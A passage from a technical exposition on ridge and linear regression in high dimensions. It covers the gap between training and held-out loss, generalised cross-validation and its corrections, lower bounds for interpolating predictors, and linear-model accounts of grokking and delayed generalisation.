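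For independent inputs of equal variance, the held-out loss has a single peak because the spectrum reaches zero at only one ratio of samples to dimensions. *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026) shows that augmenting the training data can add further peaks to the original one. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (2026) finds several peaks, even with noise-free labels, when the training set mixes sources with different input covariances.

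## How large is the gap between training and held-out loss, and can it be predicted from the training data?

For γ below 1, only label noise separates the two losses at the end of training:

training loss = σ²(1 − γ)

held-out loss = σ²/(1 − γ)

Subtracting one loss from the other, and then dividing, gives

gap = σ²γ(2 − γ)/(1 − γ)

held-out loss / training loss = 1/(1 − γ)²

| γ | Training loss | Held-out loss | Gap | Ratio |
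|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 100 |

At γ = 0.1, the training loss is about as far below the noise variance σ² = 0.2 as the held-out loss is above it, and the gap is close to 2γσ². At γ = 0.9, nearly all of the gap comes from the increase in held-out loss, because fitting noise can lower the training loss by at most σ² but can raise the held-out loss without limit.

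The ratio doesn't depend on r² or σ², so anyone who knows d and n can estimate the held-out loss by multiplying the training loss by 1/(1 − γ)². The estimate becomes less precise near γ = 1. If the label noise is Gaussian, the training loss varies between training sets with a relative standard deviation of √(2/(n − d)), which is 4.5 per cent for 1000 dimensions and 2000 samples but 14 per cent for 900 dimensions and 1000 samples.

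For γ above 1 this method breaks down. The training loss is zero, so the whole held-out loss is gap:

gap = σ² + r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1)

In the running example, the gap is 2.29 at γ = 1.1, 0.90 at γ = 2 and 1.12 at γ = 10. The training loss alone can't be used to estimate the gap here, but the training inputs and labels together can.

### Leaving out one sample

Leave-one-out cross-validation can set the penalty and also give an almost unbiased estimate of the held-out loss, because it tests each student on a sample missing from that student's training set. For ridge regression, this takes only one fit instead of n.

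The fitted values of a ridge student are a fixed matrix times the list of training labels. Let hᵢ be the i-th diagonal entry of that matrix, which is the amount by which fitted value i changes when label i goes up by one. Let w be the weights fitted to all n samples and w₋ᵢ the weights fitted without sample i. Now put sample i back, but change its label to w₋ᵢ·xᵢ, the value that the second student predicts for it. The restored sample then adds no error, so w₋ᵢ is also the best fit to all n samples with the altered label. (The penalty on the summed squared error, nλ, stays the same throughout.) Changing the label from yᵢ to w₋ᵢ·xᵢ has moved the fitted value from w·xᵢ to w₋ᵢ·xᵢ, so

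w₋ᵢ·xᵢ − w·xᵢ = hᵢ(w₋ᵢ·xᵢ − yᵢ)

and rearranging gives

yᵢ − w₋ᵢ·xᵢ = (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)/(1 − hᵢ)

The left side is the error on sample i when the student is trained without it, and the right side uses only the ordinary fit. For example, with hᵢ = 0.9, a training error of 0.1 on sample i means an error of 1 when that sample is left out.

The sum of the hᵢ is the effective degrees of freedom,

df = Σ s/(s + λ)

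where the sum runs over the eigenvalues of S. A direction with s much larger than λ counts as almost one full weight, and a direction with s much smaller than λ hardly counts. Without a penalty, df is simply d or n, whichever is smaller.

The Marchenko–Pastur derivation has already supplied the value of hᵢ. In the notation used there, hᵢ = xᵢᵀGxᵢ/n, and xᵢᵀGxᵢ is close to dm/(1 + γm) for every sample, where m is short for m(−λ). All the hᵢ are therefore nearly equal to their average, df/n, and

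1 − df/n = 1/(1 + γm)

Replacing each hᵢ by the average and taking the mean of the squared errors gives

held-out loss ≈ training loss/(1 − df/n)²

Statisticians call the right side generalised cross-validation, or GCV. *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression* (Shinkyu, 2026) traces it to work by Craven and Wahba in 1978 and by Golub and colleagues in 1979. We can compute it from the training loss and the eigenvalues of S, without knowing r² or σ². With no penalty and γ below 1, df = d and the factor is again 1/(1 − γ)².

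K-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into a few large parts and tests on each in turn, works less well. Luo, Li and Sur (2024), in *ROTI-GCV*, note that it estimates held-out loss incorrectly in the proportional limit. This happens because each student trains on noticeably fewer samples. With five parts and γ = 1/2, each student trains on 80 per cent of the data, so its γ is 0.625. Its held-out loss in the running example is 0.53, compared with 0.40 for a student trained on all the data.

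The formulas for ridge regression allow an exact check of GCV in the proportional limit. The training loss of a ridge student is

r²λ²(m − λm′) + σ²(1 − γ + γλ²m′)

where m′ is the average of 1/(s + λ)² as before. The next table multiplies this by the GCV factor. The result agrees with the held-out loss calculated directly from the signal and noise errors in every row.

| γ | λ | df/n | Training loss | 1/(1 − df/n)² | Held-out loss |
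|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.115 | 3.0 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.072 | 7.8 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.97 | 0.0032 | 1032 | 3.28 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.049 | 17 | 0.82 |

The two students at γ = 1 show why GCV is useful for choosing a penalty. The one with λ = 0.001 has by far the lower training loss, but its GCV value is almost six times as high. The other three rows use the best penalty, λ = γσ²/r². At that penalty, the training loss simplifies to σ²(1 − df/n) and the held-out loss to σ²/(1 − df/n). These are the formulas for an unpenalised student with df/n in place of γ.

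### When the student fits every label

With γ above 1, letting the penalty go to zero sends both the training loss and 1 − df/n to zero, so GCV becomes 0/0. Its limit is finite, however. Let K be the n-by-n matrix XXᵀ/n and y the list of labels. The training errors are λ(K + λI)⁻¹y, and 1 − df/n is λ times the trace of (K + λI)⁻¹ divided by n. The factors of λ cancel, which leaves

GCV at zero penalty = (|K⁻¹y|²/n) / (tr K⁻¹/n)²

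A small example shows that this is still a test on unseen samples. Take two inputs, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), with labels 3 and 1. A student with three weights fits both labels exactly. Trained on the second sample alone, the minimum-norm student has weights (½, 0, ½) and predicts ½ for the first input, an error of 2.5. Trained on the first sample alone, it predicts 1.5 for the second, an error of −0.5. The mean of the two squared errors is 3.25, which matches the formula.

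In the proportional limit, the squared component of the labels along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue s averages r²s/γ + σ². Over the n eigenvalues of K, 1/s averages 1/(γ − 1) and 1/s² averages γ/(γ − 1)³. Substituting these gives

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ² + σ²/(γ − 1)

which is exactly the held-out loss. At γ = 2 the estimate is 0.90, from a student whose training loss is zero.

### How reliable is the estimate?

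The penalty λ chosen by GCV depends on the same data as the GCV estimates of held-out loss, so those estimates have to be accurate across all candidate penalties at once, not just at one fixed λ. Their largest error over the candidates has to go to zero, which is called uniform consistency. If that largest error is δ, the held-out loss at the chosen penalty is at most 2δ above the lowest among the candidates.

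Hastie and colleagues proved uniform consistency for independent inputs of equal variance and a teacher in a random direction. As Shinkyu recounts, Patil and colleagues extended the result in 2021 to correlated inputs, fixed teachers, and penalties that are zero or slightly negative. A negative penalty rewards large weights, but still gives a sensible fit if λ stays above minus the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. Shinkyu also allows the true rule to be nonlinear, provided the variance of its nonlinear part vanishes as d grows. The nonlinear part can still be very large on rare inputs. One of his examples adds a jump of size d with probability 1/d³. The theorem excludes γ = 1.

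Stark and Dörnemann add a rate of convergence that also covers γ = 1. Over any fixed range of positive penalties, the error of GCV is of order 1/√n, and so is the extra loss from using the penalty it selects. They also found a flaw in the 2021 proof by Patil and colleagues, which adapts a 2011 lemma of Rubio and Mestre. According to the lemma, the average of n terms, each with mean zero given the other samples, must go to zero. Stark and Dörnemann construct coin-flip inputs for which all n terms equal the same random sign, so the average is always +1 or −1. The 2021 theorem may still be true, but its proof needs another argument at that step. Shinkyu's proof relies on several of the 2021 results and may need the same repair. The result for positive penalties holds either way.

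The estimate also works for kernel ridge regression, in which a linear student receives a possibly infinite list of nonlinear features of each input. In *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024) prove that GCV stays close to the held-out loss over a range of penalties that includes zero, with explicit error bounds at finite n. Their formulas use an effective penalty, which in our units is λ/(1 − df/n). A student with n samples and penalty λ recovers, on average, the same share of the teacher as a student with unlimited data and the effective penalty. At γ = 1/2 and λ = 0.1, the effective penalty is 0.17. The GCV factor is the square of the ratio of the effective penalty to the actual one, and this ratio can be computed from df without knowing the true input covariance.

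### Samples that are not independent

Every version of the argument so far assumes that an omitted sample is unrelated to the remaining ones. Duplicates violate this assumption, because when one copy of a sample is left out, the other remains in the training set. Suppose that d = 1000 and each of 2000 samples appears twice. The student seems to have γ = 1/4, but it learns no more than it would from 2000 samples. Its training loss is 0.10 and its held-out loss is 0.40. GCV estimates the held-out loss as 0.10/0.75² = 0.18, which is below the noise variance of 0.2, the minimum possible for any student.

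Suppose the inputs still come in identical pairs but each label has its own noise, as when someone measures the same object twice. The training loss is 0.15, the held-out loss is 0.30, and the GCV estimate of the held-out loss is 0.27. The inputs are the same in both cases, but the true ratio of held-out to training loss is 4 in the first and 2 in the second, so no correction factor computed from the inputs alone can be right for both.

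Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*, analyse Gaussian inputs with arbitrary correlations between samples, as in financial or climate records, and show that GCV fails there. If the label noise has the same correlations as the inputs, as in the first example above, a corrected factor makes the estimate exact in the proportional limit. They call the corrected estimate CorrGCV. If the noise has different correlations, they find an obstruction to any estimate of this kind.

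In simulations by Atanasov and colleagues, the correlation between two samples decays exponentially with the time between them. With a decay time of 0.01 steps, the samples are practically independent and all the estimates agree. With a decay time of 100 steps, earlier corrections underestimate or overestimate the measured held-out loss, while CorrGCV matches it. CorrGCV requires knowing the correlations between samples. They also analyze test points that are correlated with the training data, and show how much a test on the near future overstates the accuracy of a long-range forecast.

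Luo and colleagues study inputs whose joint distribution stays the same under any rotation of the input space, but whose eigenvalues can follow almost any pattern. Examples include Gaussian time series in which each input resembles the previous one, and heavy-tailed inputs in which a few samples are far longer than the rest. GCV is biased for such data because it converts training loss to held-out loss using the self-consistent equation for m, which holds only for the Marchenko–Pastur spectrum.

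Luo and colleagues' correction, ROTI-GCV, starts from the formula for the ridge training loss, which remains valid for any spectrum if m and m′ are computed from the measured eigenvalues. At each penalty, the training loss is a known multiple of r² plus a known multiple of σ². In the running example at γ = 1, it is 0.028r² + 0.218σ² for λ = 0.2 and 0.171r² + 0.447σ² for λ = 1. The observed training losses are 0.072 and 0.260, and solving the two equations gives r² = 1 and σ² = 0.2 up to rounding. To reduce the effect of chance, Luo and colleagues fit r² and σ² to the training losses over a grid of penalties, then substitute the estimates into the formula for the held-out loss. They prove that the resulting estimate of held-out loss is uniformly consistent over any fixed range of positive penalties.

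The same method corrects the estimate for the paired inputs with separate noise. The training loss of 0.15 is σ²(1 − 1/4), so σ² is 0.2. The measured eigenvalues have an average 1/s of 2, so the absorbed noise is 0.2 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 and the held-out loss is 0.30, the correct value. The method assumes independent label noise, so it would not help with the duplicated file. It also assumes that the teacher is not aligned with particular eigenvectors. Luo and colleagues observe that in real data the signal often lies along the leading eigenvectors, and they extend the method to treat those separately.

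### A limit on all linear predictors

GCV estimates the loss of one particular student. Ghosh and Belkin ask what losses are possible at all for a linear predictor with d features and n samples. Suppose an algorithm always brings the training loss down to τσ² or less, with τ below 1. Then its expected excess loss satisfies

excess loss ≥ (σ²/γ)(1 − √τ)²

The bound needs only very weak assumptions: the labels have finite variance, the label noise has variance at least σ² at every input, and the n-by-d feature matrix has full rank. It holds for any finite n and d and for any algorithm, even one that is given the best predictor in advance.

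The form of the bound follows from a short argument when the features are independent with equal variance and d is much larger than n. The list of n noise values has length about σ√n. If the residual is no longer than σ√(τn), the student's weight error must produce a list of length at least σ√n(1 − √τ) on the training inputs. Because d is much larger than n, all n nonzero eigenvalues of XXᵀ are close to d, so a weight error of length b produces a list of length at most b√d. The excess loss is b², so it is at least (n/d)σ²(1 − √τ)². Ghosh and Belkin prove that unequal eigenvalues can't lower this excess loss on average.

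By this result, a linear predictor cannot have both a training loss well below the noise variance σ² and a nearly optimal held-out loss unless it has many more features than samples. A predictor that fits every label needs at least 100 features per sample to keep its excess loss at or below 1 per cent of σ². The minimum falls to 25 if the training loss is a quarter of σ², and to 8.6 if it is half. For the excess loss to fall as n^(−α) while τ stays below 1, the number of features must grow at least as fast as n^(1+α).

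Having many features is necessary but not sufficient, because the bound omits the signal in null directions. In the running example, at γ = 2 and τ = 0, the bound is 0.1 but the actual excess loss is 0.7.

Near γ = 1 the bound is far too low, and the Marchenko–Pastur law gives a much better one. At γ = 1 exactly, the smallest possible excess loss is

σ²(1 − τ)²/(4τ)

At γ = 1, the smallest excess loss that any algorithm can achieve is 0.125σ² for τ = 0.5, not much above the general bound of 0.086σ². For τ = 0.01 it is 24.5σ², while the general bound is 0.81σ². Halving a small training loss roughly doubles this minimum.

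### How the gap grows during training

GCV gives the wrong held-out loss for a student in the middle of training when df is the sum of 1 − exp(−st) over the eigenvalues s. In the running example, at γ = 1/2 and t = 1, the estimate is 0.47 and the held-out loss is 0.50. At γ = 2, the estimate is 0.91 instead of 0.83 at t = 1 and 1.77 instead of 0.86 at t = 4, and the estimate keeps growing with t. The shortcut for leaving out one sample requires the student to be the best fit to a penalised loss. A student stopped partway is not, and its weights depend on the whole path of training.

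Errors measured by actually leaving out each sample still track the held-out loss along the entire path of gradient descent in high-dimensional least squares, according to a 2024 proof by Patil and colleagues cited in Yang and Chaudhari's *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2025). To explain how the gap builds up, Yang and Chaudhari train one model on all n samples and another on n − 1, from the same starting weights, and follow the difference between their losses on the omitted sample. Averaged over the choice of omitted sample, the expected difference is the held-out loss with n − 1 samples minus the training loss with n, which is nearly the gap when n is large.

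The lemma linking the two quantities assumes that more data never raises the held-out loss. The unpenalised student violates this assumption just above γ = 1, where the final held-out loss rises with n. But the link only requires that a single sample makes little difference, which is true at any fixed time in the proportional limit.

The difference starts at zero and obeys

d(gap)/dt = −c(t) × gap + p(t)

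The perturbation p(t) drives the two models apart because one trains on an extra sample. This perturbation is proportional to how much the gradient varies from sample to sample. The contraction factor c(t) describes how strongly the n − 1 shared samples pull the models back together. The equation holds for any differentiable loss, including a neural network's.

Yang and Chaudhari illustrate the advantage of following losses instead of weights with an example in which every training sample is one of two orthogonal inputs and the labels are noise-free. A trained linear model makes errors only if all n samples are the same input, so the average gap is of order 2^(−n). An older bound based on the length of the weights is of order 1/√n. With 20 samples, 2^(−n) is about a millionth and 1/√n is about 0.2.

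In high-dimensional linear regression, both factors can be calculated. The gradient for one sample is its error times its input, and the squared length of an input is close to d. Averaging over the samples and dividing by n gives, for the squared loss used here,

p(t) = 2γ × training loss

The gap therefore grows fastest at the start, when the training loss is largest. At γ = 1/2 the initial rate is 1.2, and the gap reaches 0.25 by t = 1. It is 0.24 at t = 4, then climbs slowly to 0.30. Late in training, the perturbation settles at 2γ(1 − γ)σ² because there is some noise the student can never fit, and the contraction factor settles at 2(1 − γ)²/(2 − γ). At γ = 1/2 these values are 0.1 and 1/3, so they balance when the gap is 0.1 ÷ (1/3) = 0.30, the same value as at the start of this section.

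At γ = 1, the perturbation and the training loss both shrink like 1/√t, but the contraction factor shrinks faster, as 0.71/t. The gap therefore keeps growing as √t, at the same rate as the absorbed noise.

For γ above 1, both factors decay exponentially to zero and the gap converges to a finite value. With noisy labels, the contraction factor eventually becomes slightly negative. In the running example at γ = 2, this happens before t = 8, when the training loss is below 0.001. The training errors are then too small to increase the difference between the two models, but the model trained without the omitted sample is still fitting noise along the slowest directions, and its error on that sample keeps rising.

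## Can the spectrum alone produce late generalisation, or grokking?

In grokking, a model's accuracy on held-out data rises long after its accuracy on the training data. Power and colleagues reported this in 2022 in a small transformer trained on arithmetic tasks. The network fitted its training examples early, did badly on all others for a long time, and then suddenly got nearly all of them right. Many explanations assume that the network changes how it computes its answers. Levi and colleagues showed that a linear student can produce similar accuracy curves, although it only ever computes a weighted sum.

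A linear student predicts numbers, so accuracy needs a definition. Levi and colleagues count a prediction as correct if its squared error is below a threshold ε. This ε is unrelated to label noise, which is absent here. The teacher and student start with independent random weight vectors, each with squared length ½, so the training and held-out losses both start at 1.

### From loss to accuracy

On a new Gaussian input, the student's error is a Gaussian number with mean zero and variance equal to the held-out loss. The errors on the training samples are also close to Gaussian, with the training loss as their variance, because the list of n errors points in a random direction. One formula therefore gives both accuracies:

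accuracy = erf(√(ε/(2L)))

Here L is the training or held-out loss, and erf is the error function. The formula gives the probability that a Gaussian random variable with variance L lies between −√ε and √ε.

Accuracy barely changes until the loss L is close to ε. With ε = 0.001, a fall in loss from 1 to 0.1 raises accuracy only from 2.5 to 8 per cent. Accuracy is 25 per cent when L is 10ε, 68 per cent when L equals ε, and 95 per cent when L is ε/4. A smooth decline in loss over several powers of ten therefore produces a long plateau in accuracy followed by a sharp rise. Held-out accuracy rises later than training accuracy because the held-out loss takes longer to reach ε/4.

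### The delay formula

Late in training, only errors along directions with eigenvalues near the lower edge, s₋ = (1 − √γ)², remain. Since the training loss weights each squared error by its eigenvalue, at late times

held-out loss ≈ training loss/(1 − √γ)²

At γ = 0.9 the held-out loss is eventually 380 times the training loss. After the training loss has reached ε/4, it must fall by another factor of s₋ before the held-out loss gets there too. If both losses decay as exp(−2s₋t), this takes a time ln(1/s₋)/(2s₋). Levi and colleagues leave out the factor of one half in front of the loss, so k steps with learning rate η₀ correspond to t = 2η₀k. In steps, the delay is

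log(1/(1 − √γ)) / (2η₀(1 − √γ)²)

The delay grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and it goes to zero when samples far outnumber dimensions.

Levi and colleagues trained students with 1000 inputs, a learning rate of 0.01 and ε = 0.001. At γ = 0.1 the training and held-out loss curves were indistinguishable on their plot. At γ = 0.9 they separated widely, and the held-out accuracy rose long after the training accuracy. At γ = 1.5 the held-out loss levelled off at 1/3, which corresponds to an accuracy of only 4 per cent, so without weight decay late generalisation requires γ below 1. At all three ratios the measured curves followed the Marchenko–Pastur integrals closely.

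### How accurate is the formula?

The delay formula is much less accurate than the loss integrals it is derived from. The next table gives the number of steps to 95 per cent accuracy, calculated from those integrals, for a learning rate of 0.01 and ε = 0.001.

| γ | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Delay | Delay formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 273 | 296 | 23 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 725 | 1,156 | 431 | 716 |
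| 0.9 | 2,400 | 22,900 | 20,500 | 56,000 |

The formula overestimates the delay because it treats the whole fall in training loss as exponential and leaves out a factor of t^(−1.5). At γ = 0.9, the training loss falls by a factor of about 250 between the two crossing times. The t^(−1.5) term contributes a factor of 29 to this fall, and the exponential contributes a factor of only 9.

In an appendix, Levi and colleagues derive a correction to the formula that vanishes as ε goes to zero. At γ = 0.1 it lowers the prediction from 41 steps to 32. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001 it is undefined, because it contains the logarithm of a negative number. The integrals approach the uncorrected formula only slowly as ε shrinks. Even at ε = 10⁻⁶, they give delays of 31 steps for γ = 0.1 and 43,000 for γ = 0.9, well below the formula's 41 and 56,000. Levi and colleagues compare the formula with numerical solutions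 on a logarithmic axis covering six powers of ten, where a factor of 2.7 looks small.

At γ = 1 the formula gives an infinite delay, but for any fixed ε the true delay is finite. The held-out loss there falls as 1/√(2πt), so it reaches ε/4 = 0.00025 after about 130 million steps. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) reuses the late-time argument in a theory of in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its input. It too cancels the t^(−1.5) factors of the two losses, so its delay estimate needs the same caution.

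### More outputs and a hidden layer

If the student predicts several numbers at once, the delay first grows with the number of outputs and then shrinks. At γ = 0.9 it is longest for about 50 outputs. Levi and colleagues average the loss over the outputs, which divides each gradient by the number of outputs and slows training. They also scale the starting weights so that the initial loss is one over the number of outputs. With 700 outputs the loss starts at 0.0014, barely above ε, so it has little further to fall before most predictions count as correct.

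Adding a hidden layer changed little in their experiments. They trained networks with 1000 inputs, 50 or 200 hidden units and 5 outputs. With linear hidden units, the curves followed the one-layer theory with a smaller effective learning rate, and this was approximately true for a network with 200 tanh units.

The calculation treats the overall size of the two layers as constant, which Levi and colleagues justify by the small learning rate. But the learning rate scales the changes in the layers' size and in their product equally, so a small rate cannot keep the size fixed while the product changes. A better reason is that the product needs to change very little. Each layer starts with a squared length of ½, while the initial error in the product has a squared length of 0.0025 for 200 hidden units. The test therefore covers networks whose weights stay near their starting values.

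### Label noise and weight decay

Levi and colleagues also consider noisy training labels, and incorrectly state that noise leaves the student's dynamics unchanged. Their derivation expands the squared error into the noise-free loss plus the noise variance, but omits the product of the noise and the student's error. The gradient of that product is a constant, Xᵀε/n, where ε is the vector of noise values, and it makes the student fit the noise.

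At γ = 0.9, the training loss ends at 0.1σ² and the excess loss at 9σ², so a noise variance of just 0.00003 keeps the final held-out accuracy below 95 per cent for ε = 0.001, even if we judge predictions against the noise-free teacher. The omission leads the conference version to the reverse result, in which the training loss levels off at σ² and the excess loss still goes to zero. The first preprint added the noise variance to the held-out loss instead of the training loss, but it also assumed that the noise leaves the dynamics unchanged. The conference version's plots for noisy labels show its own formulas, so they do not test the claim.

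With weight decay, the student stops slightly short of the teacher. For γ below 1 and small λ, the averages of 1/s and 1/s² give the final losses:

training loss ≈ r²λ²/(1 − γ)

held-out loss ≈ r²λ²/(1 − γ)³

In this set-up r² = ½. The limits that Levi and colleagues print are twice as large, although their own integral gives the smaller values. Their weight-decay parameter is 2λ. The factor of two matters near the threshold. At γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.0005, the printed limit puts the final held-out loss at 0.00025, exactly the loss that corresponds to 95 per cent accuracy. The integral gives 0.00010, which corresponds to 99.8 per cent accuracy.

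Their qualitative conclusion that too much weight decay prevents the late rise is correct for γ below 1. At λ = 0.005, held-out accuracy stops at 38 per cent. For γ above 1, the held-out limit does not hold, because the teacher's components in null directions remain in the error. At γ = 1.5 these components alone leave a loss of 1/6, so weight decay raises final held-out accuracy only from 4 to 6 per cent.

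### A proof for ridge regression

Weight decay can produce a much longer delay when it has large starting weights to remove. Xu and colleagues proved this for a linear student with more features than samples, in work presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. The proof covers three stages:

1. The training loss quickly falls below a target ε.
2. The held-out loss stays above a chosen level c, at least as large as ε, long afterwards.
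3. The held-out loss eventually falls below ε.

The first two stages have different clocks. Training data shrink the error along a direction with eigenvalue s at rate s, while only weight decay shrinks the starting weights in null directions, at rate λ. If s_min is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of S, w(0) the starting weights and b the maximum length of a feature vector, the number of steps needed to fit the training data is at most

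ln(6b²|w(0)|²/ε)/(2ηs_min)

For d Gaussian features of variance 1/d, and c = ε, the number of steps before the held-out loss reaches ε is at least

ln((d − n)ν²/(8dε))/(2.02ηλ)

where ν² is the variance of each starting weight. The penalty λ appears only in the second bound, so a small enough λ makes the delay as long as we like.

In their default experiment, Xu and colleagues used 100 samples, 1000 features, a step size of 1, ν² = 1, λ = 0.0001 and ε = 0.01. The upper bound on the fitting time is then about 1,500 steps, and the lower bound on the generalisation time is about 12,000. Solving the dynamics directly gives times of about 215 and 23,000 steps, so the actual delay is about twice what the bounds guarantee. In their simulations, the time to generalise grew in proportion to 1/λ, and both times grew with the logarithm of ν². Using fewer samples sped up fitting, while adding features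 had little effect on either time.

They saw the same qualitative dependence in a two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained. In that experiment the teacher was the zero function, so training only had to shrink the network's output. They also observed a delay in ridge regression with noisy labels, but have no proof for that case.

The third stage depends on the earlier sample-size condition, that b is bounded and n is at least of order b⁴|w\*|⁴/ε². Ridge regression on exact labels never gives weights longer than the teacher's, so all its predictions lie within b|w\*| of zero. For predictors bounded this way, the training loss is close to the held-out loss once n is large, however many features there are. If b stays fixed as d grows, each of d equal-variance features has a variance of at most b²/d, so errors in null directions have little effect on new predictions. For unit-variance inputs,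 b grows with d, so the floor remains. The simplified bound above also assumes that ε exceeds |w\*|²/d, the loss from always predicting zero.

Xu and colleagues describe Levi and colleagues' earlier linear analysis as lacking weight decay, but that analysis does include it. The two analyses differ instead in the cause of the delay, which is small positive eigenvalues near γ = 1 for Levi and colleagues and zero eigenvalues combined with large starting weights for Xu and colleagues.

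### What does linear grokking show?

Levi and colleagues conclude that the late rise in accuracy is an artefact of the threshold and does not show a change from memorisation to understanding. The loss does not change its behaviour as it passes ε/4. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023), which reports grokking in Gaussian processes and linear models, interprets their result the same way. *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking* (2024) fits one S-shaped function to both training and held-out accuracy curves, and suggests that the common shape might point to a threshold mechanism. Xu and colleagues find that their held-out loss declines smoothly, but a plateau appears when they plot the share of predictions with squared error below ε.

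The threshold explains the plateau and the sharp rise, but not the delay. At γ = 0.9 the held-out loss takes 9.5 times as long as the training loss to fall to 0.00025, and this gap would exist even if accuracy were not measured. When the training accuracy reaches 95 per cent, the held-out accuracy is still only 17 per cent, although the held-out loss has already fallen from 1 to 0.02. The held-out accuracy therefore does not reflect most of what the student has learned by then.

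A stronger limit applies without noise or weight decay, where the excess loss falls at a rate equal to twice the current training loss. Since the training loss only falls, the held-out loss must fall fastest at the beginning and ever more slowly afterwards, whatever the eigenvalues are. The spectrum of a fixed covariance matrix therefore cannot explain why a network's held-out loss stays high at first and then drops faster, at least for independent inputs of equal variance.

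Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, demonstrate grokking in the loss itself. They trained a two-layer network, without weight decay, to predict the square of the input's component along one unknown direction. At first the weights moved too little to change what the hidden units responded to, so the network behaved like a linear model with fixed features. These initial features suit linear functions much better than quadratic ones, so a fixed-feature model with D inputs needs on the order of D² samples to learn the task, while a network that adapts its features needs only on the order of D. With a sample size in between, the network first fitted the training data using its initial features and generalised poorly. The held-out loss fell later, as the hidden weights aligned with that direction.

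Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant. A larger constant made the features change more slowly and lengthened the delay, while a small one removed it. In the limit of a very large constant, the network stays a linear model and its final held-out performance is poor. This is good evidence that the late improvement came from new features. The same adjustment made grokking gradually disappear in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. Kumar and colleagues agree with Levi and colleagues that accuracy curves in regression depend too much on the chosen metric, so they study losses.

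Levi and colleagues do not offer their mechanism as a general theory. They note that grokking in other settings can involve a loss that rises before it falls, and special structure in the weights. Their model has neither. Their test on modular addition gives the linear account only weak support. They trained a two-layer network with squared activations on addition modulo 48, varying the share of all sums used for training from 0.5 to 0.9. The delay roughly followed an inverse-square law in γ, as in the linear formula, but around a fitted critical value instead of 1. In these runs γ was between 0.05 and 0.08, where the linear model has almost no delay.

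### Delays in linear classifiers

In classification, a prediction is right or wrong without any adjustable threshold, and even a linear classifier can generalise late. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) studies two classes that a flat boundary can separate with a margin. Training with an exponential loss soon classifies the training data correctly, and the few points nearest the boundary then dominate the gradient. If one class has more of these points, they shift the boundary's offset in the wrong direction, and the classifier recovers slowly because its effective step size shrinks as 1/t. The delay is set by this imbalance and does not depend on the Marchenko–Pastur law.

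Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, find a closer analogue of the γ = 1 case in logistic regression. When the training data are almost separable from the origin, the student stays near a poor solution for a very long time because the loss is nearly flat in some directions. The held-out loss also rises and falls during training, which the noise-free linear student cannot reproduce.

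*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* combines the spectrum with a slow feature. One input coordinate equals the label times a small number a, and d further coordinates are random. The student learns the useful coordinate through a product of two weights, so its gradient is small at first, while the random coordinates let it fit a share γ of the labels quickly. Only the remaining share, 1 − γ, drives the useful weight. Without weight decay, the time to generalise is therefore proportional to

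1/(2a(1 − γ))

With 400 samples, 360 random coordinates and a = 0.01, this is 500 multiplied by a logarithm that depends on the starting weights and the target accuracy. Held-out accuracy reaches 95 per cent only after the useful weight reaches 83 per cent of its final value. The delay grows as γ approaches 1, because noise from the random coordinates still spoils predictions after the student has learned most of the useful weight. Simulations match the predicted times. In this model, the slow growth of the product causes the delay, and the ratio of dimensions to samples determines how much longer it becomes.

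## What changes when inputs are correlated or pass through random features?

The results so far assume that new inputs vary equally in all directions, but correlated inputs, such as the neighbouring pixels of an image, vary more in some directions than in others. The eigenvalues ν₁, ν₂, …, ν_d of their true covariance matrix C may therefore differ widely. Let aᵢ be the teacher's component along the i-th eigenvector of C. An error eᵢ in estimating aᵢ adds νᵢeᵢ² to the excess loss, so errors of the same size add more loss in high-variance directions.

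### One equation for any covariance

The leave-one-out derivation of the Marchenko–Pastur law needs only one change. The number xᵢᵀG₋ᵢxᵢ, which was close to the trace of G = (S + λI)⁻¹, is now close to the trace of CG. The other steps are the same, and they show that G behaves on average like the inverse of λI + C/(1 + tr(CG)/n). If we define κ = λ(1 + tr(CG)/n), then λG behaves like κ(C + κI)⁻¹, and substituting this into the definition gives

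κ = λ + (κ/n) Σ νᵢ/(νᵢ + κ)

Bordelon and Pehlevan obtain an equivalent equation from the training dynamics.

This κ is the effective penalty from the section on cross-validation. On average, the student misses a fraction κ/(νᵢ + κ) of the teacher's component along the i-th eigenvector, so it learns directions with νᵢ well above κ and misses those with νᵢ well below it. The sum in the equation counts the learned directions, and it equals n when there is no penalty and n is below d.

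The missed signal is one source of error. The other is noise in the student's estimates, which comes from everything in the labels that the student cannot predict, meaning both label noise and missed signal. The variance of that unpredicted part is the held-out loss itself, so the held-out loss appears on both sides of its own equation:

held-out loss = σ² + Σ νᵢaᵢ² κ²/(νᵢ + κ)² + (D/n) × held-out loss

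where D = Σ νᵢ²/(νᵢ + κ)². Solving for the loss gives

held-out loss = [σ² + Σ νᵢaᵢ² κ²/(νᵢ + κ)²] / (1 − D/n)

The training loss is (λ/κ)² times this, which is generalised cross-validation read backwards.

Setting every νᵢ to 1 and λ to 0 recovers the earlier results. For γ below 1, κ is 0 and D is d, so the loss is σ²/(1 − γ). For γ above 1, κ is γ − 1 and D/n is 1/γ, so the loss is σ² + r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1).

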